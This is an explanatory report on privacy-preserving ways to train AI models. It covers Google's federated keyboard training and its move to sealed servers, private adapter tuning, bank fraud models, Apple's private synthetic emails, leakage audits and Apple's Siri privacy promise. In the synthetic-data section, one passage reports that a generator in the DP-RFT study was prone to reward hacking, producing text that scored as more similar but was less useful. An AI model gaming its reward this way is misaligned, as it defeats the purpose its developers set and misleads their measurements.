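While Google trained a Japanese model with the old system, 35.5 million devices were available at some point, but only 8.5 million (24%) had contributed after 38 days and 3,000 rounds. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any, for instance because someone unplugged the phone. The rounds had room for 19.5 million contributions, so the average contributor took part more than twice.

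A phone was more likely to get a task if it was available often, or at times when few others were. In 2019, Google saw four times as many phones taking part at the busiest time of day as at the quietest in a mostly American group. Google also invited 30% more phones than it needed and ignored the slowest to reply, which works against people with old phones or poor connections.

The 35.5 million also exclude anyone whose phone never met the conditions. Bonawitz and Eichner's team acknowledged that in some countries, most people rarely have unmetered internet access. At the time, Google also required a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory. *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (2020) found that cheap phones contribute less, but that a phone's state, such as whether it is charging, matters more than its hardware.

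If people with cheap phones use different slang or mix languages more often, the model will predict their words less well. Google said in 2019 that its live tests would reveal an inferior model, and that it had so far seen no problem. But a test that averages over all users can miss harm to a minority. In *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026), leaving low-end phones out of training hardly changed a model's overall accuracy, but reduced by 16% a measure of how fairly it served different types of phone.

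### Google's 2026 redesign

In September 2026, Daly and colleagues reported that Google had moved the training off people's phones. The new system works in five steps:

1. Google publishes the training program in a public log, along with fingerprints of the software that will run it.
2. The phone checks the log, encrypts its training examples, and attaches a policy naming the only programs that may use them.
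3. Google stores the encrypted examples, which it can't read.
4. A key service releases the decryption key only to a trusted execution environment (a sealed server) that runs a program named in the policy. The key service itself runs on sealed servers.
5. The program trains the model, adds the noise, and releases only the protected result.

A phone now has to send its data only once, instead of downloading a model and finishing training while still plugged in. For the Japanese model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days, from more than twice as many devices as the old system had reached in 38 days. It used all the uploads, and each had the same chance to influence the model. Most of the available devices that didn't upload had no suitable data. The new system removes much of the bias caused by timing and slow processors, but phones still need wi-fi and power, so people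 without them are still left out.

Having all the data in advance also allows better privacy, because the program can space out each device's contributions as widely as possible. The old system had to use whichever phones were available. The table compares the two systems for an English model. The first three rows describe 5,000 rounds of training, and the last two compare the model Google tested with the one it had in production.

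| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds that any device took part in | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between a device's contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise needed for ρ = 0.232, as a multiple of C | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Privacy budget (ρ) | 0.641 | 0.215 |

Google compared the two models in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group and found no significant change in how fast people typed or how often they altered words. The redesign made training faster and more private but did not noticeably improve the keyboard. By Bun and Steinke's formula, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the two privacy budgets correspond to ε values of about 8.3 and 4.7. Even the smaller ε is numerically looser than VaultGemma's 2, but it applies to a whole device, while VaultGemma's applies to a single sequence of text.

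### Sending the data away from the phone

McMahan and colleagues' original definition required a phone's data to stay on the phone. The new system sends the data off the phone in encrypted form. Google had already redefined federated learning in 2024 around people's control over their data and the programs that use it, wherever the computing happens. A company that has told its customers "your data never leaves your device" would break that promise by adopting the new system.

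The protection now depends on the sealed servers. Google's run on AMD and Intel processors, and the physical attacks that Trail of Bits noted affect both. A successful attacker would get what people typed, in readable form. A break-in at the old servers would have exposed updates, though a single update can give away most of the text behind it. The new system also stores millions of people's examples in one place for weeks, which makes it a more attractive target. The decryption keys expire to limit this risk. With a 30-day key, for example, six days of collection leave 24 for training. Daly and colleagues describe enforcement of the time limit as "best-effort".

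Outsiders can check much more than before. With the old system, an expert could take apart the software on a phone, with considerable effort, but could not see what Google's servers did. The new training program is public, and anyone can rebuild the server software from its source code and compare the fingerprints. This addresses one of Dittmar and colleagues' complaints about Apple's sealed servers. Google can still keep secret a step that prepares each user's data, as long as the public program guarantees privacy whatever that step does.

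Public code protects people only if someone competent reads it. A flaw in the noise calculation would harm everyone equally and might look like an ordinary programming mistake. The redesign still seems better for most users, who could never check the old system and now benefit if even one outside researcher checks the new one. Someone who distrusts the chip makers could reasonably prefer the old system, and can opt out of either.

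The largest model Google has trained this way so far has 10 million parameters, one three-hundredth the size of Apple's standard phone model. Google ran the training on as few as 14 machines and expects to need graphics chips inside the sealed area for much larger models.

### Tuning large language models

Training a large model on phones is not feasible. *FedKRSO* (2026) reports that adjusting all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model requires at least 58 GB of memory, about five times what a good phone has. Each phone would also have to send 14 GB per round, which would take nearly four hours at one megabyte a second.

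Researchers therefore have each device train and send only an adapter, a pair of small tables B and A whose product corrects the model. But averaging the B tables and A tables separately causes an error. Suppose each table is a single number, and one phone has B = 1 and A = 1 while another has B = 3 and A = 3. Their corrections are 1 and 9, which average to 5, but averaging the tables separately gives B = 2 and A = 2, for a correction of 4.

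Noise makes matters worse. If β and α are the noise in the two tables, the correction becomes

(B + β)(A + α) = BA + Bα + βA + βα

and the last term multiplies noise by noise. Developers can avoid this by never training A, but the adapter then learns less. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix*, have each participant train only B during a round. The server then combines the corrections and splits the result into a new B and a new A, so both improve over time. On a test of school mathematics, their 13-billion-parameter model scored up to 46% higher than models trained with earlier private methods.

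*DP-FedLoRA* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) avoids the averaging error by placing the participants' tables side by side, which preserves every correction exactly. But the combined adapter grows with each participant, so the method suits a small group better than a keyboard's millions of users. With 256 phones and adapters of rank 8, the two combined tables for a layer of 2,048 rows and columns would together be twice as large as the layer itself.

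Small groups get much weaker privacy. Luque, López and Sant (2026), in *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs*, tuned models that transcribe speech, with language components of 1.1 to 3 billion parameters. In one model, the trained parts, including adapters, had 2.7 million parameters. They simulated 316 participants, each with one speaker's audiobook recordings, and used about 94 in each of 40 rounds. Relative to C, the noise in their average was about the same as Gboard's. To keep it that low with so few participants, they had to add only one-seventieth as much noise to the total. By Bun and Steinke's rule, a single round at that noise level gives ρ = 50, or an ε of about 100, which is too high for a meaningful formal guarantee.

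They also found that one clipping limit for the whole model affects its parts unequally. The noise nearly hid updates to the part that processes sound, which were about a tenth the size of updates to the language part. Giving each part its own share of the limit avoided the worst failures of methods that divide the limit layer by layer.

Other projects are designed for participants with powerful computers. *Federated Foundation Models Fine-Tuning with Heterogeneous Compressed Clients* (2026) tuned models of 7 and 13 billion parameters over 10 rounds. It gave participants compressed copies, which roughly halved the graphics memory they needed. *Photon* (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch by connecting separate computing sites over slow links. It shows that federated training can work at that scale, but its purpose was to pool computing power, and it provides little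 evidence about learning from data on private phones.

The sealed-server approach looks more promising for a large assistant. Google already uses it to train models larger than a 2.7-million-parameter adapter. The difficulty is running the multi-billion-parameter model that the adapter belongs to, though Apple and Meta already run large models on sealed graphics chips to answer requests. Training takes more memory and computing than answering requests, but the obstacle seems to be engineering and cost.

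### Banks that share a fraud detector

Federated learning is easier between organisations because each has reliable connections and plenty of data. Banks have a particular reason to use it. A criminal can spread money across several banks so that no single bank sees the pattern, and privacy rules make it hard for banks to pool customer records.

The survey *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (2025) describes a test with five simulated banks and 6 million mobile transactions. The shared model identified fraud about as well as one trained on all the data in one place, scoring 0.99 out of 1. Real fraud is probably harder to detect than the cases in the test. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026) reports good results with several participants, usually within a few rounds, and reports that adding differential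 privacy was feasible.

Secure aggregation hides little when only a few banks train a model together. With two banks, each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. So the banks also need to add noise, but noise distorts an average of five banks' updates much more than an average of 6,500 phones' updates. They can add much less noise if they guarantee privacy for each customer instead of each bank, because each customer is a tiny part of a bank's data.

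## Can synthetic data stand in for users' messages?

Federated learning trains a model on people's own words. A company can instead train on artificial messages and use people's real ones only to check which artificial ones are realistic. This works fairly well for teaching a model what messages look like, but badly for teaching it facts that appear only in private text.

### One round of Apple's method

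To improve email summaries, Apple has a model write artificial emails without access to anyone's mail. Phones compare these with their owners' recent mail and report the closest match, adding random noise to the report. Apple then uses the artificial emails selected most often to produce training or test data, or writes variants of them and starts another round.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for how much a message concerns leisure and one for how much it concerns work. "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?" might be (0.9, 0.1), and a message about an invoice (0.1, 0.9). Someone's real email, "Squash on Saturday at ten?", has the embedding (0.8, 0.2). Its distance from the tennis message is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, and its distance from the invoice message is √(0.7² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.99, so the phone picks the tennis message as the closer match.

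Suppose 10,000 phones each choose one of four messages. Each phone reports its true choice half the time and otherwise reports one of the four at random, which gives ε = ln 5 ≈ 1.6. These settings are invented because Apple's description doesn't include the real ones. Each message gets about 1,250 random reports, so Apple subtracts 1,250 from each message's total and doubles the result to estimate how many phones chose it.

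| Message about | Phones that pick it | Expected reports | Typical error in Apple's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 4,000 | 3,250 | 80 phones |
| A parcel | 3,000 | 2,750 | 77 phones |
| An invoice | 2,950 | 2,725 | 76 phones |
| Choir practice | 50 | 1,275 | 66 phones |

The tennis message clearly gets the most reports, but Apple can't tell whether the choir message matches 50 phones or none. For the next round, it might replace the choir message with a copy of the tennis message that says "soccer" instead of "tennis". If the soccer version gets more reports, Apple has learned something about people's invitations without seeing any of them.

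### Private evolution and privately tuned generators

Apple says it expanded on recent research, and its steps closely resemble a method called private evolution. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced the method for images, and *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to text as Aug-PE. A model writes candidate texts, each private text counts as a vote for the candidate closest to it, and the candidates with the most votes are kept. The model then makes candidates for the next round by rewording the ones kept, or by blanking out some of their words and filling the gaps.

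Aug-PE adds noise once to each candidate's vote total instead of on every device. One private text changes one total by 1, so by Bun and Steinke's formulas, ten rounds with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ need noise with a standard deviation of about 17 votes. A candidate therefore needs several dozen votes to stand out from the noise, however many people take part.

The alternative to private evolution is to train a generator on the private messages with DP-SGD, then have it write as many artificial ones as the company wants. The generator can learn the style of the private text, whereas private evolution can only select for it. But the training software has to process the messages themselves, and the company needs access to the model's parameters. In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Google researchers Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) avoid training by putting private texts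 in a model's prompt and adding the privacy protection as the model chooses each new token. Tokens that are predictable without the private texts use none of the privacy budget.

Xie and colleagues compared private evolution with tuned generators by training small models on the synthetic text and testing them on real text. The models had to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews, the research area of papers from their OpenReview reviews, and the next word in PubMed medical abstracts. Each cell gives the accuracy at ε = 4, then at ε = 1. The last column gives the accuracy of models trained without privacy on the same number of real texts (5,000 for Yelp and 2,000 for the others).

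| Task | Tuned GPT-2 Large | Aug-PE with GPT-2 Large | Aug-PE with GPT-3.5 | Real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp ratings | 68.7% / 68.7% | 67.3% / 66.5% | 67.8% / 66.8% | 70.5% |
| OpenReview areas | 38.9% / 38.6% | 38.8% / 38.1% | 43.5% / 41.9% | 55.3% |
| PubMed next word | 31.2% / 31.1% | 27.9% / 27.2% | 32.5% / 32.4% | 34.6% |

When both methods used the same generator, tuning did slightly better on the reviews and clearly better on the medical abstracts. Private evolution did better on two of the three tasks when it used GPT-3.5, which nobody outside OpenAI could tune privately. It also needed much less computing time, taking 27 to 139 GPU hours to produce 100,000 Yelp reviews, compared with about 1,770 for tuning.

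The private data contributed little to the PubMed result, though. GPT-3.5's first batch of abstracts, written before any voting, already gave 31.9%, and all the rounds of voting without noise raised this only to 32.7%. Voting helped much more on OpenReview, where it raised accuracy from 34.4% to 45.4%.

*DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by rewarding the generator according to noisy scores of how similar its output is to the private texts, which the generator never processes. At ε = 1, a GPT-2 model trained on the resulting imitations of WildChat conversations correctly predicted 45.0% of tokens in real ones, compared with 43.5% when trained on text from Aug-PE and 33.0% when trained on text from the untuned generator. The method also beat Aug-PE on medical abstracts and news, but did slightly worse on meeting transcripts. Its generator was prone to reward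 hacking. Without a check that it was following its instructions, it produced medical abstracts that were more similar to the private ones but less useful for training.

Private evolution is harder to run on phones than these experiments show, because every phone has to receive thousands of candidates in each round, and the next round can't start until enough phones have replied. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs each phone for only two short phases. The phones sort their embeddings into the cells of a grid, two servers find the crowded cells and compute a noisy average for each, and a model turns the averages into text. On four datasets, the method was about as useful as the best one that collects everyone's text in one place, but it depends on the two servers' operators not colluding.

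### What Google gained on its keyboard

Apple's description gives no measured improvement. Google has published results for synthetic text in Gboard, although it wrote most of this text without any information from users. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a large model pick out web pages on topics that people might discuss on their phones. The model also turned some of these pages into chats and wrote other chats from scratch, for an imagined person of a given age using a given app. The researchers trained small next-word models on this text and tested them on users' phones.

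| Training text | Accuracy, US users | Accuracy, Indian users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 11.82% | 4.41% |
| Selected web pages | 14.25% | 4.91% |
| Artificial chats | 13.08% | 4.01% |
| Selected pages and artificial chats | 14.52% | 5.25% |

The best mixture improved accuracy by a relative 22.8% in the United States and 19.0% in India. Most of this advantage disappeared once Google trained the models further on real typing, using federated learning with differential privacy. In the live test, the American model that started from synthetic text raised typing speed by 0.11% and reduced the share of words people had to change by 0.64%. In India, both gains were 0.05% or less. The better start did save time, as the American model reached 17% accuracy in about 600 rounds instead of 1,100. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, call private training on user data "still critical"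 for launching these models.

Synthetic text helped more with proofreading, for which Google uses a larger model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, had a Gemini model add grammatical mistakes to clean sentences and then correct them. They kept a sentence only if the correction restored the original. They also used software to add typing errors. To find the sentences most like real typing, they used results from ten earlier live tests and a small model that Google had trained privately on users' phones.

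In a live test, the proofreader trained on this data did 2.47% to 7.18% better than the model it replaced, on measures such as how often people accepted a correction. The older model had learned from mistakes on web pages, so the test shows that good synthetic data can beat web data, but not how either compares with real users' corrections.

### What synthetic messages leave out

In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) tested whether private synthetic text can pass on new facts. They generated about 200,000 records about fictional creatures and wrote questions whose answers each appear in roughly 200 of them. A 4-billion-parameter model learned from the records and wrote a synthetic version, which they used to train a fresh copy of the model. They repeated the test with recent news, using questions whose answers each appear in at least 200 articles.

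| Training text | Correct answers, creatures | Correct answers, news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Original records | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic, without privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Rewriting the records cost little of their usefulness, but adding differential privacy removed nearly all of it, even with a privacy budget far too large to give a meaningful guarantee. Private training directly on the original records did only slightly better, so the loss comes mainly from the noise and clipping. The synthetic text still resembled the original records, with a standard measure of similarity falling only from 0.83 to 0.73.

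Private evolution did no better, scoring 0.2% on the creatures with a smaller model, compared with 1.0% for the same model without training. Votes can only favour text the generator has already written, and the generator could not write the name of a creature it had never come across.

This is less of a problem for email summaries than the scores suggest, because a summariser takes its facts from the email it is summarising. Training has to give it practice on emails of realistic length, layout and subject. The loss would matter more for a keyboard that has to learn new slang. A company with hundreds of millions of users could also reduce the loss by using larger batches.

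Private synthetic text covers rare topics poorly, as it does rare facts. On the news questions, training on it helped only once about 600 articles supported an answer. The generator adds a further problem for less common languages and dialects. In Wu and colleagues' Indian test, artificial chats did worse than ordinary web pages, probably because they resembled American conversations more than Indian ones. Apple's method has a related weakness, because each phone picks the closest message it is offered even when none is close. A popular message may therefore still be a poor match.

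Artificial emails also don't show how people react to what they receive, because no one has opened them, ignored them or complained about a summary. Google recovered a little of this information by adjusting its proofreading data to fit the results of live tests. Apple could in principle do something similar by basing phones' votes only on emails whose summaries people had rejected. Its engineers would then learn which kinds of email lead to rejected summaries, but not what was wrong with the summaries.

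### Mixing real and synthetic text

For the Gboard proofreader, Zhang and colleagues combined the older examples from web pages with synthetic ones. Mixes with one to eight times as much synthetic data as web data worked about equally well, and they chose four times as much. More synthetic data improved results on synthetic tests, but training on synthetic data alone gave slightly worse results on the older examples.

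In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues explain mathematically why a mix of real and synthetic data can work best. Synthetic data makes up for a shortage of real examples, but too much of it teaches the model the generator's mistakes, so the error falls and then rises as the synthetic share grows. The best share depends on how closely the synthetic data matches the real data. They confirmed this on photographs and brain scans, so their results support the general pattern but don't give a ratio for email.

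The generator's mistakes can build up if each new model learns only from the previous model's output, an effect known as model collapse. Suppose one message in 1,000 concerns a certain topic, and each model learns from 1,000 messages written by the one before it. The chance that none of the first 1,000 covers the topic is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the topic survives, its share may have changed, which changes the risk in the next generation. With two such messages in the sample, for example, the chance of losing the topic in the next generation is about 14%. Once one model has lost it, later models can't learn it either unless fresh real data restores it. A larger sample delays the loss. Private evolution also reuses a model's output, but votes based on real texts determine which outputs survive each round. These votes seem to make the rounds useful. In Xie and colleagues' Yelp test, rewording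 GPT-3.5's first batch without any votes left accuracy at 62.3%, while rounds with noise-free votes raised it to 67.9%.

### When synthetic text leaks private facts

Apple's generator never processes users' mail, so a real phone number can appear in a synthetic email only by coincidence or because it was in the generator's training data. The risk of leaking personal details is much greater when a model rewrites private messages or trains on them.

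In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) started with 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 more, each containing an invented drug name as a planted secret (a "canary"). They repeated some of the added records up to 64 times. They then trained models on different versions of the records and tested how readily each model produced the drug name when given the start of the record or a question about the patient.

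Removing names and addresses gave little protection, because the filter didn't flag an unfamiliar drug as private. Plain paraphrasing also tended to keep the drug, because the rewriting model was instructed to preserve every medical fact. The researchers then instructed the model to replace any detail rare enough to identify the patient. This protected the secrets much better, even those repeated 64 times. The resulting models also predicted new records better than models trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8.

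But these rewrites have no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and they protect people by putting false details in the records. In the researchers' example, the rewrite replaced the invented drug with imatinib, a real cancer drug, in the record of someone with high blood pressure and tooth decay. Such substitutions would usually be harmless when training an email summariser, but a medical model could learn the false details.

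Bao and colleagues point out that a differentially private method can still produce a text very close to one person's unusual message, as long as it would have been nearly as likely to do so without that message. Their own method makes this unlikely by ignoring sparse cells of the grid, but this also drops rare topics altogether.

A real person's phone number can appear in synthetic text by coincidence rather than through a leak. To tell the two apart, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, set aside some of the private data before the synthetic text is generated. The generator never has access to this data, so any match with it is a coincidence. For example, a generator that has learned the local area code may produce a real number by chance. In one financial dataset, 271 of 763 matches with personal data were such coincidences. Matches with the data given to the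 generator are evidence of a leak only if they are more frequent than coincidence would explain.

Planted secrets can mislead an auditor who has only the synthetic text. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) reports that the strange strings that work best for testing a model directly are poor at revealing leaks in the text it generates. A model may memorise such a string but almost never use it in an ordinary message, so an auditor needs secrets that look more like the rest of the data.

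## What has Apple's privacy promise cost it in AI?

Apple relies on artificial emails, noisy polls of phones and sealed servers partly because it promised its customers more privacy than its rivals did. From 2024 until September 2026, it ruled out training its foundation models on users' data. During that time Siri fell well behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and Bloomberg's Mark Gurman has reported that privacy limits were a major cause. These limits probably made Siri harder to improve, but Apple also started late, spent little on computing and announced software that didn't work reliably, and these problems explain more of the delay.

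### What the promise covered

Apple says it does not train its foundation models on "our users' private personal data or user interactions". It made this promise when it introduced the models in 2024 and repeated it in 2025.

Apple's promise covers only "private" data, so Apple can still train on public web pages that mention people. Its crawler collects these pages, and Apple tries to filter out details such as credit card numbers before training. People can object to training on a page about them by sending Apple the page's address, but Apple may refuse, for instance if the information concerns someone else.

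The term "foundation models" excludes smaller models, such as those that recognise speech. Apple tuned some of these on what users said, under an opt-in it introduced in 2019 after the Guardian revealed that contractors were listening to Siri recordings, including some made by accident. Apple also apologised and stopped keeping recordings by default. In 2022 it admitted that a bug had turned the setting on for some people who had refused.

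Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* sets out the terms of this older opt-in. Apple may keep the audio and text of what people say to Siri, Dictation and Translate for up to two years, along with Siri's answers. Reviewers grade a small share of the requests and may see related details, such as the names of the user's contacts. Apple may keep the reviewed requests for longer than two years. Only Apple employees may listen to the audio. Apple can use transcripts to tune the models behind Siri, Search, Voice Control, Translate and speech recognition.

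Apple also collects some data from people who never opted in. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, it stores the searches they make through Siri unless they turn off the Help Apple Improve Search setting. It also records what kind of request each person made and whether Siri completed it, and may use this data to tune the same group of models.

Apple therefore trained on interaction data throughout these years, but did not use it to train its foundation models. That separation was easy to maintain when Siri was mainly a speech recogniser attached to a set of fixed commands, but it is harder now that foundation models interpret the requests and write the answers.

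### From the first demonstration to Siri AI

It took Apple more than two years to deliver the assistant it had announced:

- June 2024: Apple presents Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, and demonstrates a Siri that can find out when someone's mother is landing from the messages and emails on a phone. The first features arrive in October without it.
- March 2025: Apple says the new Siri needs more time. It also replaces the head of Siri, after delays that someone described as "ugly and embarrassing", according to Digital Watch's *Siri AI overhaul delayed until 2026*.
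- December 2025: Apple announces that John Giannandrea, its head of AI, will retire.
- January 2026: Apple and Google announce a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next foundation models on Gemini.
- May 2026: Apple agrees to pay $250 million to settle a class action over its claims about Siri.
- June 2026: Apple presents the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, and begins testing it with a limited number of users over the summer.
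- 14 September 2026: Apple releases Siri AI to the public with iOS 27, its new iPhone software.

THE Journal's *Apple Unveils Redesigned Siri AI* (2026) reports that the lawsuit accused Apple of misrepresenting what Siri's AI could do, and that Apple settled without admitting wrongdoing. Apple earned about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year, so the $250 million settlement was less than a day's profit. The settlement is also a poor measure of what privacy cost Apple, because customers sued over advertised features that Apple couldn't deliver. Apple could have avoided the suit by waiting to advertise them until they worked.

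The agreement with Google is more expensive. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. That is less than 1% of Apple's annual profit, and the privacy promise may not be the only reason Apple needed Google's help.

### The new request in iOS 27

When people turn on Siri AI, Apple now shows them a screen headed "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence". There it asks them to help improve "foundation models and Siri" by letting it collect what they say and type to Siri, Dictation and Translate. They can choose "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now" (Miller, 2026, *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*). Miller emphasises that Apple collects the same types of data as under the older opt-in, but it may now train its foundation models on them.

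The amount of personal information in that data is likely to grow, though. Apple's terms now cover a person's conversation history if they use the new Siri app, and they can ask the new Siri more personal questions than the old one could handle, such as what a friend wrote about a divorce. If the history includes Siri's answers, as the term "conversation history" suggests, it will contain facts from messages written by people who never agreed to have them collected.

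Apple labels the data with a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't tied to the user's account. Apple can still connect a wrong answer with the complaint that follows a minute later, the kind of exchange that Jin et al. and Kleine Buening et al. trained on. But it can't easily build a long history of one person's preferences, and it would have trouble finding a user's old contributions if they withdrew permission. Users can do so at any time, as AppleInsider's *How to make sure that Apple won't use your Siri AI data* explains, but withdrawing doesn't undo adjustments already made to a trained model.

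Apple says it takes steps to remove personal details and that "review personnel" may look at the data. *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that it is unclear whether these reviewers work for Apple or for a contractor.

Apple has since narrowed its promise. The German site MacTechNews, in *Siri AI und KI-Training*, found that Apple's post about its models stated the promise without exceptions until the end of August. Apple then added an exception for people who explicitly choose to help improve the models. A separate support page still had the old wording on 5 September. The promise still covers anyone who doesn't opt in, except for what other people's conversations reveal about them.

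AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) treats the change as a sign that Apple needs customer data to make Siri AI work well. That may be true, but asking for data shows only that Apple expects it to be useful. Apple has reversed an absolute promise, but its approach is still much more cautious than that of most chatbot companies. ChatGPT users contribute their conversations to training unless they change a setting, whereas iOS 27 users can decline by tapping "Not Now" when asked.

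The screen steers people towards agreeing. MacTechNews points out that the button for sharing is blue and prominent while the one for refusing is grey, and that "Not Now" suggests Apple will ask again. Refusing also does not limit what Siri can look through to answer questions. In *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Klosowski (2026) says that Siri's greater usefulness has come with deeper access to the phone.

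Apple may not need many people to agree to let it train on their data. If 300 million people used Siri AI and 1% of them opted in, it would have 3 million contributors, twice as many as Google had for Gboard's first federated next-word model. Because each addition of data reduces error by less than the one before, a small but varied group could provide much of the benefit. In that case, the old promise held back Apple's AI mainly because Apple didn't ask users for their data.

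### Gurman's explanation

In May 2026, Gurman reported that Apple's concern for privacy had held back its AI. He considered the company's "more restrictive approach to collecting, analyzing, and using customer information" a major factor in its failure to catch up, according to Macworld's *Revealed* (2026). A year earlier, MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) said that Apple had struggled to collect enough data to train its language models, and Digital Watch reported that Apple had acknowledged synthetic data alone wasn't giving reliable results.

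Gurman is well informed about Apple, but the explanation also suits the company, because being late on principle looks better than being late through mistakes. Heise's *New chatbot Siri* reports that Bloomberg expected Apple to use its June conference to contrast itself with competitors that train on users' interactions. The claim may still be true, but Apple's interest in it is a reason to want evidence beyond the word of people inside the company.

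The phrase "collecting, analyzing, and using" also covers three handicaps. Apple had fewer real requests to train on, and only this handicap follows directly from its promise about training. Its engineers saw fewer failures, which made it harder to find out what to fix. And Apple had to make its models fit on the phone or in a sealed server, because it wanted personal data to stay there.

The timing suggests that a lack of user data was not the main cause of the 2025 delay. Bloomberg reported that the new Siri features worked between two-thirds and 80% of the time in Apple's own tests. Customers had never used the features, so no company in Apple's position could have had logs of their reactions. The testers were Apple employees, and Apple could ask their permission to study every failure. More data on what people ask assistants to do would have helped, but Apple already had some from the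 2019 opt-in.

Rivals also built good assistants before they had much user data. OpenAI had no ChatGPT conversations to train on when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its forerunner, InstructGPT, learned from only tens of thousands of real users' prompts, with about 40 contractors writing and ranking the answers. Apple could have paid people to contribute that many prompts. Anthropic is an even closer comparison. Until it changed its policy in 2025, it trained on consumers' chats only when they submitted feedback, and Claude was already one of the leading models by then.

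This evidence is weaker for the years after a product's release. Once hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot, its maker learns what they want and where the chatbot fails. OpenAI and Google had years of such feedback before Siri AI appeared. The experiments with chat logs found mostly modest gains, but these can accumulate. A company that can't see its users' corrections will also fix some faults late or not at all.

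### Other reasons for the delay

Apple came to generative AI reluctantly. According to MacTechNews' *Federighi beantwortet, warum man Chatbots ablehnte*, Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software, was as opposed to it as Giannandrea until ChatGPT appeared, though people tend to blame Giannandrea. Microsoft's presentation of Copilot, which uses OpenAI's technology, reportedly helped change Apple's mind. Even after Apple began investing heavily, its executives said publicly that they didn't want Siri to become a chatbot.

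Apple was also short of computing power. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had approved in 2023 a doubling of the AI team's chip budget, but the finance chief cut the increase to less than half of what Cook had approved. Apple spent about $13 billion on buildings and equipment of all kinds in its 2025 financial year, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $91 billion in 2025. Apple rents much of the computing it uses for training, so these figures exaggerate the gap in computing power, but it was still large.

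Leadership changes also slowed Apple down. Apple moved Siri to a new manager in March 2025, and in July Meta hired Ruoming Pang, who led the team that built Apple's foundation models. Departures can result from a project's struggles as well as cause them, so their effect is hard to judge.

In interviews in June 2025, Federighi gave a software explanation. He said Apple had built a first version of the new Siri that worked, but not reliably enough to release, and that it had to move to a different design. An assistant that finds a flight in one app and sends the time through another can fail at any step. If we assume that each of four steps works 93% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 75% of the time (0.93⁴ ≈ 0.75), which is within the range that Bloomberg reported. A fairly good model can therefore still make an unreliable product.

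### What evidence would separate the explanations

These causes can all be real at once. They do predict different things, and Apple has, or could collect, most of the relevant evidence.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too few real requests to train on | The same model does much better on new Siri requests after training on opted-in ones, with everything else unchanged |
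| Engineers couldn't see failures | Common faults lasted for months after release, and engineers fixed them quickly once someone reported them |
| A late start | Apple's models improved about as fast as its rivals' had at the same stage, only later |
| Too little computing | Quality rose with more computing, with no new user data |
| Unreliable software | Most errors came from searching the phone or operating apps, and persisted when Apple substituted a better model |

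Apple trained the models behind Siri AI on Google's AI chips, with much more computing than before, while its unconditional privacy promise was still in force. Its graders preferred the new standard server model on 64.7% of text prompts and the 2025 version on 8.7%. For the standard phone model, which is about the same size as its predecessor, the split was 45.6% to 23.3%. Apple therefore made a large improvement without training on its users' data. But the graders worked for Apple and compared the new models only with Apple's earlier ones, so the figures don't show how far it has caught up with other companies.

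Apple's new models also don't prove that user data was unnecessary, because Apple built them in collaboration with Google, which trains on people's chats with Gemini. If Gemini's abilities carried over to Apple's models, Apple may have benefited from the data of Google's users, many of whom own iPhones. Apple's privacy promise applies to what Apple does with its own users' data, so it doesn't cover what its suppliers have learned from their users' data.

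The new opt-in allows a better test. It covers Siri, Dictation and Translate, but not reactions to email summaries, so Apple could compare how quickly Siri and the summaries improve. Suppose Siri's failure rate drops from 20% to 14% in a year, while the share of bad summaries drops from 20% to 17%. Better models would help both, so Siri's extra 3-point drop would be a rough estimate of what the opted-in data contributed. Apple may also put more effort into Siri, which would inflate the estimate. Training two copies of a model, one with the opted-in data and one without, would give a more accurate estimate.

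### What Apple gained

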